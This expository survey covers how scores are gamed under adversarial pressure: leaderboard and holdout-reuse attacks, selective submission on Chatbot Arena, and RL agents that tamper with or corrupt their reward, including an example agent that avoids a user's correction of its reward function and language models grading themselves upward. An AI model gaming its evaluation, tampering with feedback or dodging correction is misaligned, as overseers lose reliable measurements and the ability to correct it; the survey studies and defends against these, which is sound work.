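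In the following weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high-income or intelligent. The app used an ordinary rule, fitted by a standard method called LASSO, for some participants and the resistant rule for others. The researchers also randomly varied whether participants saw the rule. Those who did got the formula in plain language and a calculator to try out different behaviour.

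#### Results

Revealing the rule reduced performance by 23% for the ordinary rules (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and by 9.3% for the resistant ones (standard error 4.2). The resistant method therefore removed 59% of the loss caused by revealing the rule, but the standard error of that figure is 18.7 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 95%. The 2020 version gave losses of 23% and about 8%, and the 2023 version gave 17% and 6%. The resistant rules did better in all three analyses, but these use the same experiment, so they aren't independent confirmation.

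The benefit also depended on what the app was guessing. Björkegren and colleagues' online appendix (2026) gives predicted errors for two of the outcomes, based on the measured costs:

| Outcome and rule | Error if the rule is secret | Error if participants know it |
|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary rule | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Income, resistant rule | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Intelligence, ordinary rule | $4.97 | $4.99 |
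| Intelligence, resistant rule | $4.97 | $4.98 |

For income, the resistant rule loses about a cent of accuracy while the rule is secret but saves nearly 30 cents once people know it. For intelligence, there was almost no loss to prevent. The researchers chose outcomes partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, so the average benefit would probably be smaller for randomly chosen outcomes. They also excluded some weeks from the main analysis because of technical faults, but the resistant rules still did better when they included the usable data from those weeks.

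A cheaper way to estimate the costs might be good enough. The researchers also asked online workers and experts how people would respond to hypothetical payments. For income, a rule based on those answers had a predicted error of $3.64 when participants knew the rule. This achieves most of the improvement without 19 weeks of experiments.

A resistant rule is not necessarily stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. It is the best rule given how people will respond, but Björkegren and colleagues warn that ordinary retraining on the data it produces may lead to a different rule. A lender who adopted a resistant rule and then resumed routine retraining could lose the benefit. The experiment doesn't show how quickly this would happen, because it gave participants a new challenge every week, while a lender's customers could study the same rule for months.

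## How often a fixed test can be reused

Each score reported from a fixed test reveals a little about the test. A search can use that information to raise its score without getting better at the task, even if nobody falsifies an input or tampers with the scoring.

Machine learning researchers usually fit a classifier to a training set and score it on a holdout set (or test set), data kept out of the fitting. Accuracy on the holdout is a fair estimate of accuracy on the whole population as long as the classifier doesn't depend on the holdout. But Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that people rarely use a holdout only once. They look at the score, change a setting and try again, and from then on their classifiers depend on the holdout.

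Each request for a score is a query. Queries are non-adaptive if the searcher fixes the whole list before seeing any scores, and adaptive if later queries depend on earlier scores. Here the searcher adapts while the test stays the same.

### The majority-vote attack

Suppose a holdout has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and the labels are coin tosses, so no classifier can really be more than 50% accurate. An attacker submits 400 random lists of answers. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Whenever a list scores below half, the attacker flips every answer in it, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. After flipping, the average score with $n$ labels is

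$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 50.4\%.$$

The attacker then takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each label. On any one label, an average of 201.6 lists are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The average is therefore 0.16 standard deviations above the 200 needed for a tie, and the majority is right about 56% of the time. So the combined list scores about 56% on the holdout, while its accuracy on new data is still 50%. With $k$ lists, the score is roughly

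$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The best single list of the 400 scores only about 51.5%. Voting does better because it uses the information in all 400 scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards lists that score below half, which would reach about 54.5% here. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) weights each vote by the list's score, which would reach about 58%. In all these versions, only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough.

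Reporting less precise scores doesn't help much. If the organiser rounds every score to a whole percentage point, the attacker can ignore the lists reported at 50% and still reach about 57% with the rest.

An honest analyst can do much the same thing by accident when combining the features that happened to work on the holdout. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1983 simulation by Freedman, in which choosing variables and fitting a regression on the same data produced apparently significant relationships where none existed. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes a deliberate attack that used only reported scores to reach fourth place out of 848 in one stage of a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions.

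### Fixed lists and adaptive queries

For a list of $k$ classifiers fixed in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that any of their scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The largest error therefore grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. With adaptive queries, it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a holdout of 10,000 labels, the difference is large:

| Submissions | Error limit for a fixed list (95% confidence) | Inflation from the majority vote |
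|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,500 | 2.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points |

The gap between the two rates depends on how much information the analyst receives. Suppose the analyst follows a fixed rule and gets $b$ bits of feedback in total. The feedback can take at most $2^b$ values, so the rule can lead to at most that many final classifiers. These could all be listed in advance, so the inequality for fixed lists applies with $2^b$ in place of $k$, and the error is at most of order $\sqrt{b/n}$. An organiser who reports every score reveals at least a few bits each time, so $b$ grows with $k$. To make a holdout last longer, the organiser has to reveal less information about the scores.

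### Adding noise

If the organiser adds random noise with a standard deviation of two points to every reported score, the attacker often flips the wrong lists, and the majority vote of 400 reaches only about 51.5%. Getting back to 56% would take about 17 times as many submissions. But the noise also typically shifts an honest competitor's score by about two points.

This defence draws on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single label has much effect on the reported scores, the scores can't reveal much about any one label. Feldman and colleagues give the worst-case error with noise as roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ for $k$ queries to a holdout of $n$ examples, so the number of queries a holdout can support for a given error grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$.

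Thresholdout, the algorithm that Dwork and colleagues propose, uses the holdout more sparingly. It compares a classifier's average score on the training set with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it only confirms this, and the analyst learns nothing else. If they are far apart, it reports the holdout score with noise added. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has "training set" here, apparently by mistake.)

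In the coin-toss example, suppose the training set also has 10,000 labels and "close" means within three points. Nearly all the random lists score close to 50% on both sets, so Thresholdout confirms the 400 training scores, and the attacker has only those scores to decide which lists to flip. The majority vote then scores 56% on the training set and 50% on the holdout. Thresholdout detects the gap and reports a score of about 50%. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in $n$, as long as the analyst overfits the training set at most about $n^2$ times.

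### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism withholds most scores. It reports a new submission's score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is one point and the attacker's best score is 50%. A random list has about a 1 in 44 chance of scoring above 51%. Once one does, the next list has to score above 52%, and the chance of that is about 1 in 30,000. The attacker will probably see one improvement in 400 submissions and learn almost nothing from the rest.

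The proof uses the counting argument above. With a margin of $\eta$, the reported score can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of the improvements describes all the feedback. A smaller margin allows more improvements and reveals more, while a larger one makes the reported score less precise. The best compromise gives an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

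This bound starts high but grows very slowly with the number of submissions. With 10,000 labels and the best margin, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 16 points for 400 submissions and 19 points for a million. The guarantee is no use at 400 submissions, where the majority vote inflates an undefended score by only 6 points. It becomes useful with very many submissions, because without a defence an attacker could change one answer at a time, watch whether the score rises or falls, and know all 10,000 labels after 10,001 submissions.

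The Ladder does much better in practice than its guarantee suggests. In simulations with 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt found that a majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than the expected gain from the best of the random lists. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm when entrants compete honestly.

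*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee by adding randomness, which reduced the error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) identifies a weakness when a competitor has $M$ accounts, each with its own record. Its bound on the number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $M$, so ten accounts would require ten times as many labels. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record per leaderboard position instead of one per competitor, which makes extra accounts useless.

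### Limits on any defence

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive queries. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order $n^2$, which existing methods roughly achieve by adding noise.

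Both proofs use an analyst who identifies the data points in the sample. The technique comes from tracing pirated films. A distributor gives every customer a copy with different hidden marks, so that a pirated copy reveals who leaked it, even if several customers mixed their copies. Similarly, the analyst designs queries whose answers reveal a member of the sample, and encrypts them to hide their values on points outside the sample from the method that answers them. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about $n^2$ queries to identify each point, while Steinke and Ullman's identifies nearly all of them with about $n^2$ queries in total. The analyst can then choose a query on which the known points are unrepresentative of the population.

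Methods that take exponential time can get around these limits and answer exponentially many adaptive queries, unless each data point has a very large number of attributes. The Ladder also gets around them, because it only has to keep track of the best score, not give an accurate answer to every query.

The analyst in both proofs also knows the whole population from the start and lacks only the sample. A researcher with that much knowledge would not need a holdout. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every possible analyst, but they give little evidence of how much ordinary researchers overfit.

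### Evidence from reused benchmarks

Researchers have used some public test sets thousands of times, and the damage appears to be much smaller than the worst case. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the standard image benchmarks, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that a difference between the old and new images explains most of the drop. The models also ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy on both sets of images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that newer models remained better on the new images. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, since their designers had longer to adapt to the old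 test.

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it scores competitors on one part of the holdout during a contest and on another at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that both sets of labels came from the same distribution, which removes the main doubt about the image studies. But only the final ranking decides who wins, so competitors have little to gain from inflating their earlier scores.

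Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. In each run they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied in 48% of runs, almost always because they picked the same setting. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main analysis, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when all models were tuned in the same way.

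This is weaker evidence about adaptive reuse than it may seem, because the 30 settings in each run were random and didn't depend on earlier scores, so the slow $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ rate applies. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed a broader collection of tuning runs and found overtuning in about 40% of them.

There are several plausible reasons why real overfitting is so limited:

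- Researchers often use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Blum and Hardt observe that someone who does this is in effect running the Ladder on themselves.
- Models trained for the same benchmark make similar mistakes, so a thousand of them reveal much less than a thousand random lists.
- Many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. Knowing that a guess is probably wrong gives away the right answer if there are two options, but not if there are a thousand. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, gained about 3% with 5,000 queries. The majority vote would gain about 10 points on a coin-toss test of that size.

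### Selective submission

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best brought an advantage of about 100 rating points. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

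Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates its score even if nobody learns anything about the test. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-rated one will, on average, be rated about 20 points too high, while a competitor with a single submission gets no such bonus. Rating the winner again using only new votes would remove the bias. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, but its size still depends on how many attempts a company gets.

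The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. The model could also have improved at answering the kinds of question Arena users ask, and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain carries over to other uses.

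These findings are compatible with the stable rankings on older benchmarks. If all competitors reuse a test to a similar extent, their scores rise by similar amounts and their order stays the same. But if one company gets 27 attempts and another gets one, the order can change even though each score contains only a modest error, especially near the top, where ratings are close. Fregonara and colleagues found that test-set tuning did little harm when everyone did it, but gave an unfair advantage over a competitor who tuned on validation data. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the Arena publish every result, including those for private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

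Language models may also train on a test's questions before they are ever scored on it, because their training data includes huge collections of web pages. Counting queries or adding noise to scores doesn't prevent this. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on how benchmarks have worked so far, recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that no model has an advantage merely from more preparation.

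## When the adversary can alter the score without limit

A model that has trained on a test's questions gets a misleading score, but the score is still a correct count of its right answers. If an adversary can tamper with the scoring, the count itself may be wrong. The main theory of this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states, receives a numerical reward in each state, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The agent takes the place of the search method, and it can also be the adversary if some of its actions affect how the reward is computed or reported.

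### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants. The agent sees only the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state, $C_s$ leaves the true reward as it is. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The model covers bugs, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering alike, because it records only how the two numbers differ.

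A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far. Its regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards. The worst-case regret $\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)$ is the largest regret that policy $\pi$ can have in any world in a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds, starting from state $s_0$ and running for $t$ steps.

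Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this model. Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class allows every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy, starting state and number of steps,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \geq \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t).$$

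In words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror image reverses all the true rewards, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Because the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. In the world with the largest gap between the best policy's total reward and the worst policy's, that gap is the worst policy's regret. Any policy's regrets in that world and its mirror image add up to the gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

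With many options, the situation is worse than the factor of one half suggests. Suppose the agent picks one of $n$ options and keeps it. Whatever the displays show, one option may be worth 1 and the others 0, and the valuable one may be the option the agent is least likely to pick. The agent picks that option with probability at most $1/n$, so the worst-case regret per step is at least $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 with ten options. Choosing uniformly at random without looking at the displays achieves exactly this bound, so the scores don't help in the worst case.

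### Two worlds with the same displays

A smaller class of worlds shows the effect a partial restriction can have. Options A and B have displayed scores of 0.9 and 0.6. In world 1, both scores are true. In world 2, B is still worth 0.6, but A is worth 0.

| Choice | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A one third of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

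If the agent picks A with probability $p$, its regret is $0.3(1-p)$ in world 1 and $0.6p$ in world 2. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, where the worst-case regret reaches its minimum of 0.2.

Looking at the displays again doesn't help. If the readings were merely noisy, the agent could average them, but here A displays 0.9 every time in both worlds. Someone who starts out thinking that world 2 has a 10% chance will still think so after a million readings. (That person may reasonably choose A, which has the higher expected value as long as the chance of world 2 is below one third. But the belief has to come from somewhere other than the displays.)

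The regret of 0.2 is less than half of 0.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the class contains only two worlds and B's score is true in both. If A and B could each have any true value, the agent's best option would be to toss a coin, with a worst-case regret of 0.5.

### Treating the score as evidence

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats observed rewards as evidence about true rewards and maximises its estimate of the true ones. This can happen even when only two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there.

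For example, suppose six states display rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. An agent that thinks most displays are honest will settle in the sixth state. But the first and sixth states may be the corrupt ones, with true rewards of 1 and 1/6. The agent then misses 5/6 of a point at every step and never finds out.

This theorem describes the worst case. If the agent's initial beliefs about corruption are accurate, it does as well on average as any agent could with the same information. The theorem matters to a designer who can't be sure those beliefs are accurate.

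### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn about the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there. If a state inflates its own reward, the robot therefore never gets any evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent also gets reports about states other than the one it is in. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

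They prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- A state that the designers have made safe from corruption reports on it.
- More than $2q$ states report on it, and at most $q$ states are corrupt.

Under the second condition, a majority vote is always right. For instance, if at most one state is corrupt, three reports are enough, because at least two must be true. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per step can shrink to zero.

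Protecting and running a safe source takes substantial resources. Suppose a trustworthy inspection of option A reduces reward by 5 points. Without it, the worst-case regret is 0.2 per round, so by that measure the inspection makes up for the lost reward after 25 rounds. The agent also has to use what it learns. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models a single verified record in a corrupted-reward problem, and reports that the models could state the right reasoning and still act greedily.

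Cross-checking can also be slow, because the agent has to visit many states. Everitt and colleagues' bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the distance between states. For 100 states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, though it is loose and assumes the agent wanders at random.

The designer also has to know $q$. If there are really two corrupt states, they can outvote the honest one in the example above. If every source repeats the same falsehood, the reports agree, so the agent can't distinguish this from a world with no corruption.

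#### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies decoupling to a supervisor's ratings of actions. Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An agent rated only on the actions it takes will receive 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it will learn to press.

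In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks about the other. If it has pressed the button, it receives 11 when it asks about working and 10 when it asks about pressing. If it has worked, it receives 1 and 0 respectively. Asking about working earns one point more in both cases, so the agent learns to work.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. A button that added 10 only to the ratings for pressing it would defeat the method. The supervisor must also understand the long-term consequences of each action well enough to rate it accurately.

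Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where the agent could push around the blocks that stored its feedback. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes, and the two decoupled agents in 6% and 12%. An agent trained on feedback that it couldn't touch still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so much of the decoupled agents' tampering was probably accidental. With an added detector that penalised tampering, the ordinary agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

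The improvement came mainly from learning from the ratings rather than from decoupling. Agents that learned from the same ratings without decoupling tampered in only 18% and 26% of episodes, since they had no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which a designer with a real tampering problem wouldn't have.

### Quantilisation

An agent with no second source of information can still limit its losses by being less greedy. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one with the highest score. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

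Suppose at most one of 1,000 states is corrupt, at least 10% of states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% have 0.95 or more, and so on. An agent that chooses the state with the highest displayed reward may get a true reward of zero. If the agent instead picks at random among states that display at least $\delta = 0.968$, its expected true reward is at least about 0.94, because at least 32 states have a true reward that high and at most one corrupt state can be included with them.

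More generally, if at most $q$ of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$ and the regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2.$$

This bound is useful only if corrupt states are rare. In the example with six states, two of them corrupt, the bound is 0.82, only slightly below the 0.83 that the other agent lost.

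The agent also has to randomise over outcomes rather than over ways of reaching them. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to the shower, a random action will almost certainly lead there. For problems where the agent can't stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues give a version that draws on separate sets of states, but it is impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy first.

Their experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, the goal tiles were worth 0.9, and most other tiles were worth 0.1. A standard learning method earned an average true reward of at most 0.03. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal tiles, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. The lowest average came from $\delta = 0.8$, the threshold the formula gives for one corrupt tile in 25. The formula assumes that high rewards are common, which isn't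 true in this grid, but choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile should still have earned about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Another version of quantilisation starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a careful person might do, and draws from the best part of it. An agent that draws from the best 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, under the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If one in a million actions drawn from the trusted distribution would tamper with the score, the agent will tamper at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from.

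Quantilisation also reduces performance when nothing is corrupt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that the loss will be too large for this kind of limited optimisation to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### Removing the motive to tamper

Whether an agent will seek out a corrupted score depends on what it maximises. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that maximises observed reward and can always take an action that sets this reward to its maximum of 1. If honest work never averages more than 0.8, each step of work earns at least 0.2 less on average than tampering and gains the agent nothing later, so the best policy is to tamper at every step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for any reward maximiser whose tampered reward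 exceeds every genuine one. Both proofs assume that tampering is available and yields more reward than anything else, so the conclusion follows almost directly. They don't show how likely an agent is to discover tampering.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models on three tasks. When one model's own grades served as its reward for writing summaries, the grades rose to about 0.95 while measured quality was about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. Grades that had no effect on the reward were still about 0.55 too high for summaries. The quality measure compares wording with a reference summary, so some of that gap may come from good summaries that scored low because they were worded differently.

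*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Krakovna, analyses such motives with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to any other it affects. An agent can have a motive to change a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that quantity, to the reward it maximises. For an ordinary agent, one such chain runs through the reward function.

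The first solution they discuss is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per diamond and can either deliver five diamonds or rewrite its reward function to pay 100 points for standing still. If it scores each option with the function it will have afterwards, rewriting is worth 100 and delivering is worth 5. If it uses its current function, rewriting is worth 0 because standing still delivers no diamonds, so the robot delivers them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar 2016 result, in which self-modification is harmless for agents that use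 their current function and dangerous for those that use whichever function they will have later.

#### Motives that remain

An agent that judges by its current reward function may want to protect that function from correction. In one example, the designers want diamonds, but the initial function rewards rocks by mistake, and a user will correct the function if the agent passes by. If the agent anticipates that the correction will change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that instead plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

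Even an agent of this second design has a motive to tamper if its reward function affects the world directly. For instance, it might change the function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The agent may also falsify the function's input. A robot that earns points for the diamonds its camera sees can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows, but the designers must then interpret those beliefs correctly.

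An agent that evaluates imagined futures may also exploit errors in its own predictions, even if its reward function is secure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds on a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about proxy rewards. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. On a sufficiently rich set of policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or that give every policy the same value. The 2026 paper proves a similar impossibility result for an agent's model of the world. The original theory also guarantees that useful unhackable proxies exist when there are finitely many policies, but the paper finds no such guarantee for world models.

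Uesato and colleagues object that analysing an agent's stated objective may not reveal what its learning algorithm will do. When they left one statistical correction out of one of their decoupled agents, its tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same.

Wang and Huang conjecture in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself. Their proofs cover only the first stage, in which an agent divides its effort among several kinds of quality and the evaluation measures only some of them. Suppose there are two equally important kinds, one measured and one not, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. If the agent gives the unmeasured kind half the weight of the measured one, it will put 80% of its effort into the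 measured kind, and total quality will be 5% below the best possible.

They also claim that the distortion keeps growing as the evaluation covers a smaller share of what matters, but this doesn't follow from their model. In the same example with many kinds of quality, the loss is about 3.5% when the evaluation covers a tenth of them and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss falls because most kinds then compete for effort mostly with others that the agent undervalues equally.

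### What has to stay out of reach

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of tampering by assuming that the agent cannot affect the reward mechanism. The no-free-lunch theorem shows why an assumption of this kind is necessary. To identify the better of A and B, a search needs some observation whose result depends, at least on average, on which is better. If the adversary can make every observation the same in both cases, the score defines no target, however many evaluations the search makes.

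The protected source doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose an inspector examines option A and reports whether its display is true. The reports are correct only 60% of the time, but their errors are independent and the adversary can't influence them. About 130 reports would be enough to distinguish world 1 from world 2 with 99% confidence, while a million readings of the display wouldn't help distinguish them.

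A limit on the adversary, such as a maximum number of corrupt states or a corruption budget, can also provide protection. In the two-world example, the only protected fact is that B is really worth 0.6. That fact reduces the worst-case regret from 0.5 to 0.2, even though it doesn't reveal whether A's score is true.

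## How much tampering search can tolerate when it is limited

An adversary who can change any score by any amount can make scores worthless, as the last section showed, but most real attackers have less power. A gang that fakes clicks on adverts has a limited number of machines, and a badly calibrated sensor may be slightly wrong everywhere but never very wrong. How much a limit helps depends on what it restricts.

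### A budget for corrupted scores

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, add an adversary with a corruption budget $C$. Each round has four steps:

1. The player chooses a probability for each arm.
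2. Chance determines a true reward between 0 and 1 for each arm.
3. The adversary sees the probabilities and the rewards, but not which arm the player will draw, and changes the rewards.
4. The player draws an arm and sees its changed reward.

The largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds, can't exceed $C$. An arm's gap $\Delta$ is how far its average true reward falls below the best arm's.

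Click fraud is one example of tampering. Suppose a website shows one of two adverts to each of 10,000 visitors, who click on advert A 60% of the time and advert B 50% of the time (the numbers are invented). The gap is 0.1, so showing everyone B instead of A would lose 1,000 clicks. A standard method, active arm elimination, alternates the two adverts and permanently drops the one with the lower click rate once the difference exceeds a margin of error. With a common choice of margin, $2\sqrt{\ln(10{,}000)/n}$ after $n$ showings of each, the method drops B after about 3,700 showings of each and loses about 370 clicks.

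Now suppose an adversary makes every showing of A look like a failure and every showing of B look like a success. The method drops A after 37 showings of each. On average, the adversary has to change only about 41 of these 74 results, because the rest would have come out that way anyway. The site then shows B to all the remaining visitors and loses nearly 1,000 clicks.

#### Sampling at several rates

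If $C$ were known, the site could widen the margin enough to cover it, but it would then learn more slowly even when nobody was attacking. Lykouris and colleagues instead run many copies of the elimination method, and a random draw decides which copy acts in each round. Copy $\ell$ acts with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The adversary can't see the draw, so a copy that acts in one round in 64 receives about 1/64 of the corruption on average. With $C = 50$, that is less than one unit. The frequent copies drop arms quickly but unreliably, and the rare copies correct them, because whenever a copy drops an arm, all the more frequent copies drop it too. The method works without knowing $C$, since for any budget that is small compared with the number of rounds, some copy acts rarely enough to be safe.

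This protection takes a long time to work. In 10,000 rounds, the copy that acts one time in 64 acts only about 156 times, which is far too few to tell a click rate of 60% from one of 50%. With $C = 5{,}000$, the site would need a copy that acts one time in 8,192, or about once in the whole run. With probability $1 - \delta$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sum_{a \neq a^\star} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)} \, \log(KT/\delta),$$

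where $a^\star$ is the best arm. The budget is multiplied here by the number of arms and divided by the gap, so a small amount of corruption can still be expensive.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the damage to order $KC$, on top of the regret the player would have had anyway. Its algorithm, BARBAR, divides the run into epochs of increasing length. It tries an arm less often if the arm did badly in the previous epoch, but never drops it, and it ignores everything from before that epoch. An adversary therefore needs an amount of corruption proportional to the length of an epoch to mislead the player, and the effect soon fades.

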